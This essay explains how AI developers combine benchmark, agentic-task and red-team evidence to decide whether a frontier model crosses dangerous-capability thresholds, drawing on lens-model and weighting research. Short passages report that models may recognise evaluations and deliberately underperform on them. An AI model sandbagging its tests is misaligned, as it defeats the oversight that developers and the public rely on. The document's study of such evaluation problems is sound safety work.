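# How evaluators weigh indicators of dangerous AI capabilities, and whether explicit rules do better

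## How a dangerous-capability decision is made from many indicators

Before an AI company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), it tries to judge whether the model could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Many companies have published policies that define the levels of ability that worry them, and they test new models against those levels. No single test is conclusive, so the people who decide must reach a yes-or-no answer from several kinds of evidence, some of it conflicting.

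In an invented example, a company has two weeks before release to decide whether its new model could give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. On a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, the model scores 88 out of 100 in laboratory biology, where the company's previous model scored 71. The company also sets it forty agentic tasks, in which it works alone with software tools for hours to do things like plan an experiment or find suppliers. It finishes eighteen of them, or 45%. Six biologists then spend a week trying to get dangerous help out of the model and rate what they got from 0 to 10. Their ratings are 2, 3, 3, 7, 7 and 8, which average 5, although none of the biologists gave a 5.

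Each of these results is an indicator, meaning evidence that the evaluator can see. The evaluator wants to know the criterion, which is how much serious harm the model could enable or cause, but has no way to look it up.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a developer's safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one of these policies. The policies were voluntary at first, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

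Most thresholds describe how much a model could help someone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, to novices who want to create known threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The equivalent in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a "critical capability level", at which a model gives poorly or moderately resourced actors enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI quantifies severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no policy puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly", so evaluators cannot tell from a benchmark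 score alone whether a model has reached the threshold.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer's safety policy calls for additional precautions. OpenAI may not release a model at its High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next level, Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and its policy is to stop developing the model further until it has worked out what those would be. Anthropic's plan for the novice-weapons threshold includes classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and tighter security. Google DeepMind requires a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before external release, and recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to run it. Wrongly deciding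 that a model has crossed a threshold therefore delays the company and hinders legitimate biologists, while wrongly deciding that it hasn't can put a dangerous model on the market without the safeguards it needed.

Senior executives make the final decision at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designate then decides, and can also decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk assessments, but they need approval from the board and a separate trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind identifies the decision-maker only as "the appropriate governance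 function".

### What each indicator measures and misses

Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to gather and to compare across models, which makes them useful for ruling models out. If a new model does consistently worse on biology questions than one the company already considers safe, it may need little further assessment. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this use and its limits. Benchmarks cover only part of any real threat. They also saturate, meaning that leading models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. A low score can mislead, because a model that refuses to answer scores much like one that doesn't know the answer. Even a high score is weak evidence that a novice could use the answers.

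Agentic tasks are closer to real work because the model has to carry a job through and deal with its own mistakes. This matters because abilities are uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. So a score of 88 on the benchmark and 45 on the tasks can both be accurate. But the 45 depends on the tools, time and instructions the testers supplied. OpenAI treats the result of any one-off attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get from it.

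In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They can follow up a vague answer, notice a subtle error and judge whether advice would matter in practice. Frontier Model Forum rates such work as slower than automated testing but better evidence about the real world. Its weakness is that experts can score the same model differently, and the average doesn't show why. In the invented case, the biologist who gave an 8 may have found something that the one who gave a 2 missed, or one of them may just have a lower bar for "help".

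An uplift trial is the most direct measure of what the novice thresholds describe. Uplift is how much having the model improves a person's performance. Researchers recruit novices, give some of them access to the model, and compare how often the two groups succeed. Having volunteers build a weapon would be unethical, so the trial uses a harmless substitute task, and evaluators must then judge what the results imply about building the weapon. Trials are also slow, and those with few participants can miss a real effect. The invented company has not run a trial and won't run one now, because it has only two weeks left.

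The last type is experience from using the model internally. It matters mainly for thresholds about AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind reasons that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a weapons capability than its own testers did. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself, so it counts its own rate of progress as evidence. Because progress has many causes, Anthropic asks whether a doubling of the pace could plausibly come from automation rather than from more staff or computing power. Its threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on that basis in November 2026.

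Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release. This problem affects all the formal tests, and developers have started to look for it directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a single model, has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

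### From measurements to a verdict

Better prompts, more runs and a larger panel of biologists all improve the measurement of each indicator, but they don't help evaluators decide how to combine the indicators. The company could run its benchmark a hundred times and establish that the score is 88.0, and it would still not know how much weight to give that 88 relative to a 45 on another indicator.

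Evaluators today mostly combine indicators by holistic judgment, weighing the evidence in their heads or in discussion without a fixed rule. Companies acknowledge this fairly openly in their policies. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, and a model that stays below them may need no further study. But the decision itself "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how far the reviewers trust each test. Reviewers who want more evidence can order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which may draw on expert opinion as well as test results. When a model reaches one, the company assesses it more closely, and may move the alert threshold if it finds the model is still far from the critical level. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which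 evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In a February 2026 note on its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The alternative is an explicit rule, a procedure that someone fixes in advance and that turns indicator values into a score or a decision. Three simple ones are enough to show what is at stake. A weighted sum multiplies each indicator by a number for its importance, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. "All must pass" declares the threshold crossed only if every indicator reaches its own line. "Any one triggers" declares it crossed as soon as a single indicator does. Here they are on the invented case, with the red-team average rescaled to 50 out of 100 and every line at 60:

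| Rule | Calculation | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | (88 + 45 + 50) / 3 = 61 | Yes |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 17.6 + 18 + 20 = 55.6 | No |
| All must pass | Only the benchmark reaches 60 | No |
| Any one triggers | The benchmark reaches 60 | Yes |

The evidence is the same in every row. The top two rows also have the same type of rule and cut-off, and changing only the weights reverses the verdict.

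Which rule makes sense depends on how the harm would come about. In a weighted sum, strength in one place makes up for weakness in another, so a model with superb knowledge and poor practical skill can land in the middle. That is reasonable if the indicators are several imperfect readings of one underlying ability. If an attack needs every one of a chain of skills, "all must pass" fits better. Frontier Model Forum describes tests with this logic, which check whether a model removes the particular "bottlenecks" that experts think stand between a novice and a weapon. "Any one triggers" suits cases with several separate routes to disaster, or an evaluator who fears that some of the tests are blind. (The names can confuse. A company that clears a model only when every test comes back safe is applying "any one triggers", seen from the other end.)

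The published policies use AND and OR to combine the capabilities that make up a threshold, but not to combine test results. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets OR one that automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, OR if progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause. Somebody must still judge whether a model can automate an attack on a hardened target, and none of the three policies attaches a weight to any indicator.

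### The lens model

Psychologists study judgments of this sort with the lens model, which describes how people infer something they cannot observe from signs they can. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, traces it to Egon Brunswik, who studied visual perception and took the image of a lens from his colleague Fritz Heider. Kenneth Hammond extended the model to expert judgment in 1955.

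A diagram of the decision has the criterion on the left, the person's judgment on the right and a row of indicators between them, like a lens through which the person looks. A line from each indicator to the criterion shows how closely that indicator tracks the truth, and a line from each indicator to the judgment shows how closely the person's verdicts follow it. If the biology benchmark has a weak link to real danger but a strong link to what evaluators conclude, they are probably relying on it too much. This isn't certain, because indicators overlap. Models that do well on a benchmark tend to do well on agentic tasks too, so a verdict that seems to follow one may actually follow the other.

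Hammond's own study shows how the method works. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. The correlation between a judge's estimates and the IQ results is called the judge's achievement. It would be 1 for a perfect match in ordering and spacing and 0 for no linear relation, and the median across the ten psychologists was 0.47. Regression, a standard statistical technique, then estimates how strongly each psychologist's judgments depended on each score. This estimate, the captured weight, may differ from the stated weight, which is the influence the judge believes or claims the score had. Kaufmann and colleagues also point to a 1964 equation that breaks achievement into parts belonging to the task and parts belonging to the judge.

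### Wrong weights and three other faults

Applied to AI, the lens model suggests that capability evaluators look at the right indicators but give them the wrong weights. They might rely too much on benchmark scores, which arrive early and are easy to compare with last year's, and too little on red-team findings, which arrive late, in prose, and with experts disagreeing. Or one alarming red-team transcript might be so memorable that it outweighs everything else. Both explanations are guesses, and no lens-model study of people who evaluate AI capabilities appears to have been published. An indicator may also have no fixed weight. If evaluators in fact use a rule like "any one triggers", an indicator's influence depends on what the others show, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that the importance of a single indicator may then be difficult or impossible to assess.

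Evaluators can also make bad decisions because they lack an indicator that matters. In the invented case, nobody watched a novice try to follow the model's advice at a laboratory bench. If a lack of hands-on skill stops most would-be attackers, the company needs another test, because reweighting the three existing results can't supply the missing information.

Inconsistency is a separate problem from poor weighting. People who see the same evidence twice often judge it differently, and two people are even more likely to disagree. A review group that weighs the indicators sensibly on average might still clear a model one day that it would have held back on another. A fixed formula removes this inconsistency, though it may have other faults, and averaging several independent verdicts reduces it.

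Even if 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 are exactly the right weights, the decision still depends on the cut-off. The invented model scores 55.6, so it passes as safe with a cut-off of 60 but not with one of 55. The right cut-off depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, which is a question of values as much as evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is a cautious cut-off, but it doesn't show whether the companies weighted their tests well. The lens model's usual measure of accuracy, the correlation between judgments and the truth, doesn't help set the cut-off either. An evaluator who rates every model 20 points too low still has a perfect correlation, but will pass dangerous models as safe.

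A single wrong verdict does not show which of these faults caused it. If the invented company concludes that a model lacks the dangerous capability and the model later turns out to help novices, the cause could be poor weights, a missing test, inconsistent judgment or a misplaced threshold. To tell these apart, researchers would need many verdicts from the same evaluators and an independent measure of what the models could do.

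## Theory: when wrong weights damage a judgment and when they do not

To tell those faults apart, researchers would need records on, say, a hundred AI models. For each model, they would need a benchmark score, an agentic-task score, a red-team rating, an evaluator's rating of how dangerous the model is, and a later measurement of how dangerous it was. They could then use the lens model equation to isolate how much poor weights reduce the accuracy of the evaluator's ratings.

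### Two regressions and one equation

Researchers first standardise every variable: they subtract its average and divide by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A benchmark score of 1 then belongs to a model one standard deviation above the average model. Next they run two regressions on the same three indicators, one to predict the criterion and one to predict the evaluator's judgment:

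criterion = e1 × benchmark + e2 × agentic + e3 × red team + remainder

judgment = s1 × benchmark + s2 × agentic + s3 × red team + remainder

The e's are the true weights, the ones that best predict the danger, and the s's are the evaluator's captured weights. Each remainder is the part that its weighted sum does not predict.

Achievement, written ra, is the correlation between the two left-hand sides. Each left-hand side has two parts, so their correlation has four pieces: prediction with prediction, remainder with remainder, and two crossed pairs. The crossed pairs are zero. A regression chooses its weights so that nothing in the remainder correlates with any indicator (if something did, a different weight would predict better), and so the remainder can't correlate with any weighted sum of those indicators either. Two pieces survive. Each is a correlation multiplied by the spreads of the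 two things correlated, which gives the lens model equation:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

A series of papers in 1964 developed versions of it, and researchers today use Tucker's, according to the Brunswik Society (2022).

Matching, G, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the evaluator's weights are proportional to the true ones. G also depends on how the indicators correlate with one another, so the same mistake in the weights can produce a high G in one set of models and a low G in another.

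Predictability, Re, is the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of the three test results that best predicts it. It is a property of the task, and it is low if the tests miss an important cause of the danger.

Consistency, Rs, is the same quantity for the evaluator. It measures how closely the verdicts follow the evaluator's own weighted sum. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the number of indicators and the uncertainty of the task are among the things that affect it. A low Rs isn't always a sign of carelessness, because an evaluator who applied "any one triggers" without error would also depart from every weighted sum, and that would lower Rs.

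Unmodelled agreement, C, is the correlation between the two remainders. According to *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), C may differ from zero because the researchers left out an indicator or because the evaluator uses one in a nonlinear way. Suppose an evaluator has spent a week talking to each model and has formed an impression that nobody wrote down. If the impression is sound, the judgment will tend to be higher than the three scores predict when the truth is also higher than they predict, and C will be positive.

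The equation also gives the accuracy of the model of the judge, a formula that uses the evaluator's captured weights in place of the evaluator. A formula has no remainder, so its Rs is 1, the second term vanishes, and its accuracy is G·Re. When C is zero, the evaluator's own accuracy is G·Re·Rs. Since Rs can't exceed 1, the evaluator then can't beat the formula, even though the formula copies the errors in the evaluator's weights, unless those weights are so bad that G is negative. When G is positive, the evaluator can beat the formula only if C is positive and large enough to make up for the evaluator's inconsistency.

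### An evaluator with the weights backwards

In an invented example, the true weights are 0.2 for the benchmark, 0.3 for the agentic tasks and 0.6 for the red team, but an evaluator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. This exaggerates the suspicion about benchmarks, since the evaluator gives the benchmark three times its true weight and the red team a third of its true weight. Only the ratios of the weights affect G.

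The covariance of two weighted sums is their correlation before dividing by the spreads. If every pair of indicators has the same correlation r, the covariance is (1 − r) times the sum of the products of matching weights, plus r times the product of the two total weights. Here the products are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.12, which sum to 0.33. Both sets of weights total 1.1, and 1.1 squared is 1.21. At r = 0.5 the covariance is therefore 0.165 + 0.605 = 0.77. The same calculation for each sum with itself gives a variance of 0.245 + 0.605 = 0.85. Dividing 0.77 by 0.85 gives a G of about 0.91.

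So an evaluator who has the weights backwards ranks models in almost the same order as the correct weights would. This result depends on r. In the last two columns below, Re and the evaluator's consistency are both 0.8, and C is zero. These values are close to the averages in published lens-model studies.

| Correlation between indicators | G, backward weights | G, equal weights | Evaluator's achievement | Same weights, perfect consistency |
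|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

With the correct weights and the same inconsistency, achievement would be 0.64 in every row. At a correlation of 0.5, teaching the evaluator the right weights raises achievement from 0.58 to 0.64, while removing the inconsistency but leaving the weights wrong raises it to 0.72. In that case, a company that spent its effort debating the weights would be working on the smaller problem. At zero correlation, correcting the weights helps more, because it still gives 0.64 while perfect consistency gives only 0.54. In general, fixing the weights multiplies achievement by 1/G and fixing the consistency multiplies it by 1/Rs, so the weights are the bigger problem whenever G is below Rs. In this example, that happens when the indicators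 correlate at less than about 0.2.

An evaluator can use a hunch to beat a formula built from the evaluator's own weights, but only if the hunch is very good. When Re and Rs are both 0.8, the second term of the equation is 0.36 times C. At a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator needs a C above 0.40 to beat the formula.

Ranking models by their red-team rating alone, ignoring the benchmark and the agentic tasks, would reach 0.74 at a correlation of 0.5, well above the evaluator's 0.58. *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) shows that a person who weighs all the indicators does better than a single indicator only if G·Rs exceeds that indicator's correlation with the criterion divided by Re. This threshold was 0.62 and 0.80 in two of the task environments constructed for the paper. For the red-team rating it is 0.92, which even an evaluator with perfect weights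 would not reach at a consistency of 0.8. Using a single indicator works this well only for someone who knows which one is best, since ranking by the benchmark alone would reach 0.56.

### Why weights often matter little

The calculation of G shows why wrong weights can do little damage. Of the 0.85 variance in each weighted sum, 0.605 comes from what the indicators share, and any weights with the same total treat that part identically. The evaluator's weights and the correct ones can produce different results only through the other 0.245, which is specific to the individual indicators. Moving weight among the benchmark, the agentic tasks and the red team therefore changes little when all three mostly measure the same underlying ability.

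A judgment can tolerate some error in the weights even when the indicators do not overlap. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gives the example of two uncorrelated indicators, X and Y. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y reverse the indicators' relative weights but still correlate at 0.80. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for this, meaning that small changes to the best weights barely reduce accuracy. From these results Dawes and Corrigan concluded in 1974 that the skill lies in choosing the right variables, which can then simply be added together.

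Equal weights are the natural test because they use no knowledge of importance. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives exact figures for two uncorrelated indicators. If one deserves three times the weight of the other, an equally weighted sum still correlates at 0.89 with the correct one. At five to one, the correlation is 0.83. However unequal the correct weights are, it can't drop below 0.71 unless the indicators correlate negatively. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, found a similar result for up to ten uncorrelated indicators when comparing equal weights with weights by rank (3, 2 and 1 for three indicators, and so on). The square of the correlation between the two totals never fell below about 0.79.

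Dawes also shows in a footnote that an average of standardised indicators predicts the criterion better than the individual indicators do on average. If three indicators each correlate at 0.5 with the danger and at 0.5 with each other, their plain average correlates with the danger at 0.61. This rises to 0.87 if the indicators don't correlate with each other, and falls to 0.54 if they correlate at 0.8. The overlap that makes wrong weights harmless also means that the second and third indicators add less.

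The best-known formal statement is a theorem in Wainer (1976), *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*. It assumes k independent standardised indicators whose true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaces every weight with 0.5. Wainer gives the expected loss as less than k/96 of the criterion's variance, or about 3% for three indicators. However, the proof adds up the squared errors across the interval without multiplying by the probability density, which is 2 for an interval half a unit wide. The mean squared error for each weight is 0.5²/12, or 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48, about 6% for three indicators. McClelland repeats the error for two indicators, giving 2.1% instead of 4.2%. The corrected loss is still modest, so Wainer's broader point holds.

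The theorem's conditions matter more than the slip. The theorem assumes a range of weights that excludes any indicator whose weight should be near zero. Wainer recommends standardising the scores and adding them up only after dropping such indicators and any whose direction is in doubt, and only if the remaining indicators correlate positively with one another.

Even when the true weights are unequal, weights estimated from data can predict worse than equal weights. Regression weights calculated from a small sample partly fit chance patterns in that sample. According to Dawes, they need 15 or 20 cases per indicator to predict new cases better than equal weights. With three indicators, capability evaluators would need 45 to 60 models whose real danger someone has measured, and they don't have that data.

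Later theorists asked how to choose weights when nobody has observed the criterion. Zhao, Bhatia and Davis-Stober (2017), in *Low Dimensional Representations in Multi-Cue Judgment*, summarise one answer, which judges a set of fixed weights by its expected squared distance from the unknown true weights. The best weights by that standard depend only on how the indicators correlate with each other. They are given by the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix, which defines the weighted sum that captures more of the indicators' common variation than any other. If all pairs correlate equally and positively, the best weights are equal. If one indicator correlates at 0.6 with each of three others, and those three correlate at only 0.05 among themselves, the weights are 0.35 for the central one and 0.22 for each of the rest.

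Zhao and colleagues tested that second pattern on 44 people, who predicted stock prices from the forecasts of four advisers and never learned the true prices. Equal weights best described the predictions of 23 people, the theoretical weights those of 10, and reliance on the central adviser alone those of 8. So some people give extra weight to a source because the others agree with it. For AI tests, that could be a mistake. If a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms on every test, the results will agree with each other and all be wrong, and no calculation based only on their agreement could detect the error.

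### When weights matter a great deal

The case for equal weights assumes that indicators rise and fall together. McClelland objects that this is rarely true of the options people deliberate over. A university doesn't need a formula to prefer an applicant with excellent test scores and grades to one with poor scores and grades. The hard cases are applicants with good scores and bad grades, or the reverse, and among them the two indicators correlate negatively even if they correlate positively among applicants in general. McClelland estimates that in typical two-indicator choices the correlation among the serious contenders lies between −0.7 and −1. At a correlation of −0.93, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variance in the correct ratings. Using the more important indicator alone would then be better.

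McClelland was writing about picking the best of several options, whereas evaluators apply a capability threshold to one model at a time. The argument still applies, because models that score high on everything or low on everything need little discussion, while models like the invented company's, strong on the benchmark and middling on the rest, need more. Among models whose three standardised scores add up to the same borderline total, one that scores a point higher on one indicator must score a point lower on the other two combined. If the three scores vary equally, each pair correlates at −0.5, and the formula for G gives −0.85. The evaluator with backward weights therefore ranks these models nearly in reverse order of danger.

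That figure overstates the problem, because models that tie on the total also differ less in how dangerous they are. If the indicators correlate at 0.5 across all models and the scores follow a bell curve, the spread of the correct weighted sum among the tied models is less than a quarter of its spread among all models. The evaluator's bad distinctions are therefore between fairly similar models. Near a capability threshold, however, a small difference can decide whether a company applies its stronger safeguards. A high G across a mixed set of models is thus poor reassurance about the borderline ones, the ones that take up a review group's time.

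Newman uses a real scoring scheme to show the effect of negative correlations between features. The Automobile Club of Southern California rated 24 cars on eleven features, including fuel economy, acceleration and interior space. Cars with good fuel economy often do worse on something else, such as acceleration. When Newman rescored the cars under three weighting schemes, a different car came first under each. Newman knew of no theory for deciding which scheme was right.

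A saturated indicator damages a judgment differently, by adding noise. Suppose leading models all score between 95 and 97 on the benchmark, and the remaining differences are noise. Standardising stretches those two points to the same spread as the other indicators, so the noise enters the judgment at the benchmark's full weight. If the benchmark's true weight falls to zero, while the agentic tasks and the red team still correlate at 0.5 and keep their true weights, the backward evaluator's G drops from 0.91 to 0.56. Equal weights on all three indicators give 0.85, and dropping the benchmark and weighting the other two equally gives 0.98. In this case, noticing that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between models matters far more than tuning the weights of the other two indicators.

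If the company adds up raw scores instead, saturation adds almost no noise but raises every total. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a benchmark score of 97 adds about 58 points to every model's total. A model that scored only 5 out of 100 on both of the other indicators would then cross a line set at 60. The totals would still rank the models soundly, but the company could not use the line to judge which ones are dangerous.

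An indicator can also change its meaning while its name and scale stay the same. A low biology score may once have meant that a model knew little biology. If developers then train their most capable models hardest to refuse such questions, a low score may come to indicate greater ability. In the extreme case, where the benchmark's relation to everything else reverses completely, G falls from 0.97 to 0.69 for equal weights and from 0.91 to about zero for the backward evaluator, who gives the benchmark the most weight. The flat maximum does not protect against this because it applies to errors in the size of a weight, not in its sign.

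An explicit rule with last year's weights would keep adding the reversed score until somebody changed it, whereas an expert reading the transcripts might notice the refusals at once. Dawes, a strong advocate of formulas, grants that human judgment has this advantage. In his view, experts are good at choosing what to look for and knowing whether it counts for or against a conclusion, but bad at combining the information. On this view, people would keep checking what each indicator means even if a formula added the scores.

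### Conditions that no weighted sum can express

For some dangers, no choice of weights classifies every model correctly. Suppose an attack needs both knowledge and practical skill, so that a model is dangerous if it scores at least 60 on both and safe otherwise. A model with 100 for knowledge and 50 for skill is safe, and so is one with 50 and 100, so a weighted sum must put both totals below the cut-off. But the total for a model with 75 on each is halfway between those two, so it also falls below the cut-off, even though that model is dangerous. The same problem arises with an "any one triggers" rule, under which a score of 60 on either is enough. Models with scores of 100 and 0, and of 0 and 100, are then dangerous, but any weighted sum that flags them both also flags a model with 50 and 50, which is safe.

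Dawes's defence of weighted sums assumes that a higher value on each indicator predicts more of the criterion, whatever the values of the other indicators. This assumption fails when a skill is essential, because extra knowledge adds no danger until the model has the skill. A weighted sum will still seldom be far wrong if knowledge and skill nearly always rise together, because few models will then score 100 on one and 50 on the other. But the abilities of current AI systems are often uneven in this way.

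The usual remedy is to apply the strict condition first and add up the rest afterwards. The car club set a minimum for each measurable feature, such as 10 miles per gallon in the city, and gave points only to cars that met every minimum. Evaluators could likewise check first whether a model can handle every step essential to an attack, and weigh the remaining evidence only if it can. The designer of the rule must then be right about which steps are essential. If attackers can buy the missing skill elsewhere, the rule will pass a dangerous model as safe when a simple sum might have caught it.

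### Where to put the cut-off

All of this concerns how well a judgment ranks models by danger, but a company deciding about one model also needs a cutoff. In 1978, Remus and Jenicke objected to Dawes and Corrigan's reliance on correlation, arguing that a measure of accuracy should include the consequences of putting people in the wrong category. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with a fixed number of places needs only a good ranking to choose the best applicants. This is a fair answer for admissions, but a capability threshold doesn't fix the number of models that will be judged safe. All the models tested in a given year might be safe, or none might be. The objection doesn't favour experts over formulas, however, because both need a cutoff.

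The line follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, given its indicators. If the company treats the threshold as crossed, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F, whenever the model is in fact safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it treats the threshold as not crossed, its expected cost is p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides and dividing by F + M gives the rule:

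act when p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs $100 million in delay and lost research. The cost of a miss is harder to estimate, because most missed capabilities may never lead to an attack. If a miss has a 0.5% chance of leading to an attack that costs $240 billion, its expected cost is $1.2 billion. The cut-off is then $100 million / ($100 million + $1.2 billion), or 7.7%. The company should apply its stronger safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 7.7%, even if it thinks the model is 92% likely to be safe. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the cut-off would be 50%.

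The p in this rule is a probability, but a weighted total such as 55.6 is only a score. To turn that score into a probability, someone has to know or estimate how often models with that total turn out to be dangerous. Two review groups with identical weights could set different thresholds because they disagree about that frequency or about how bad each type of error is.

A cautious cut-off can offset some of the harm from wrong weights. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and danger and scores both follow a bell curve. The first row uses a perfectly consistent formula with the correct weights and an Re of 0.8. Under the 7.7% rule, it misses about 10 of the dangerous models and flags about 205 of the 900 safe ones. The other rows use the backward weights, also with perfect consistency. "Same line" means the same standardised score as in the first row.

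| Weights | Cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7.7% rule | 10 | 205 |
| Backward, indicators correlate at 0.5 | Same line | 16 | 210 |
| Backward, indicators correlate at 0.5 | Lowered | 10 | 285 |
| Backward, indicators uncorrelated | Same line | 32 | 225 |
| Backward, indicators uncorrelated | Lowered | 10 | 480 |

Lowering the line restores the original number of misses in both cases, but it also holds back more safe models, about 75 more when the indicators overlap and about 255 more when they don't. In the second case, the company holds back over half of all the safe models it tests. If the weights were so bad that the score had no relation to danger, catching 90 of the 100 dangerous models would mean holding back 90% of the safe ones too.

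The costs that set the line also determine whether the trade is worth making. If a miss costs twelve times as much as a false alarm, as in the dollar example, lowering the line gains nothing in the overlapping case. Counting each false alarm as one unit, errors cost about 400 units both before and after the change, compared with 325 for the correct weights. If a miss costs fifty times as much, lowering the line reduces the total from about 1,000 units to about 800.

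## Studies that recover the weights experts actually use

Psychologists call the recovery of a judge's captured weights policy capturing, and they have tried it on clinicians, engineers, police officers and family doctors.

### How policy capturing works

Hammond's study of psychologists who estimated patients' IQs from inkblot scores illustrates the method. The researcher assembles cases in which the indicators vary, so that some patients score high on one and low on another. Each judge rates every case alone, and the researcher uses a separate regression for each judge to find the weights that best reproduce that judge's ratings. Any averaging comes afterward, because averaging first would make two psychologists with opposite habits look like one who weighs everything equally.

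The median achievement of 0.47 in that study means a typical psychologist's estimates accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the patients' IQ results. Unlike Hammond's study, many later ones have no measured outcome to compare the judgments with, so they can show that an evaluator gives a benchmark three times the weight of a red-team rating, but not whether that is a mistake.

The method needs many cases. If four uncorrelated indicators account for 64% of the variation in a judge's ratings, the margin of error on each standardised weight is about ±0.14 with 78 cases, as in Hammond's study, and about ±0.27 with 27. Under the same assumptions, a company that tried to estimate its own weights from a dozen past release decisions would get a margin of about ±0.54, which is too wide to distinguish a heavy weight from zero.

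### What five decades of studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled the lens-model studies in a meta-analysis. Their 2008 article covers 249 judgment tasks from 86 papers. The averages in the table come from their 2007 working paper, which covers 259 tasks from 78 papers. They left out studies without a criterion and studies of group verdicts. The average task had 19 judges who made 88 judgments each, and there were almost 320,000 judgments in total.

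| Tasks | Number | Achievement (ra) | Matching (G) | Consistency (Rs) | Predictability (Re) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Two indicators | 69 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Three indicators | 90 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| More than three | 97 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
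| Chance to learn | 186 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| No chance to learn | 67 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Matching averages 0.81, but the median is 0.91, because a minority of tasks with very poor matching pulled the average down. So in most tasks, the judges' weights were nearly as good as the right ones.

Many of those poor results came from tasks with more than three indicators, where matching drops from 0.88 to 0.71. The invented evaluator with backward weights had a matching of 0.91 when the indicators correlated at 0.5, and 0.67 when they were uncorrelated. Consistency hardly changes with the number of indicators, so people with more indicators to weigh apply their weights as steadily as before, but their weights are worse.

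People also did worse when the indicators deserved very unequal weights. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average achievement of 0.66 in tasks where equal weights were correct, but only 0.51 in tasks where each indicator deserved more weight than all the less important ones combined. Both matching and consistency were lower in the unequal-weight tasks. This suggests that people start out expecting indicators to count about equally. If so, capability evaluators may be slow to adjust when a benchmark saturates and one remaining indicator deserves most of the weight.

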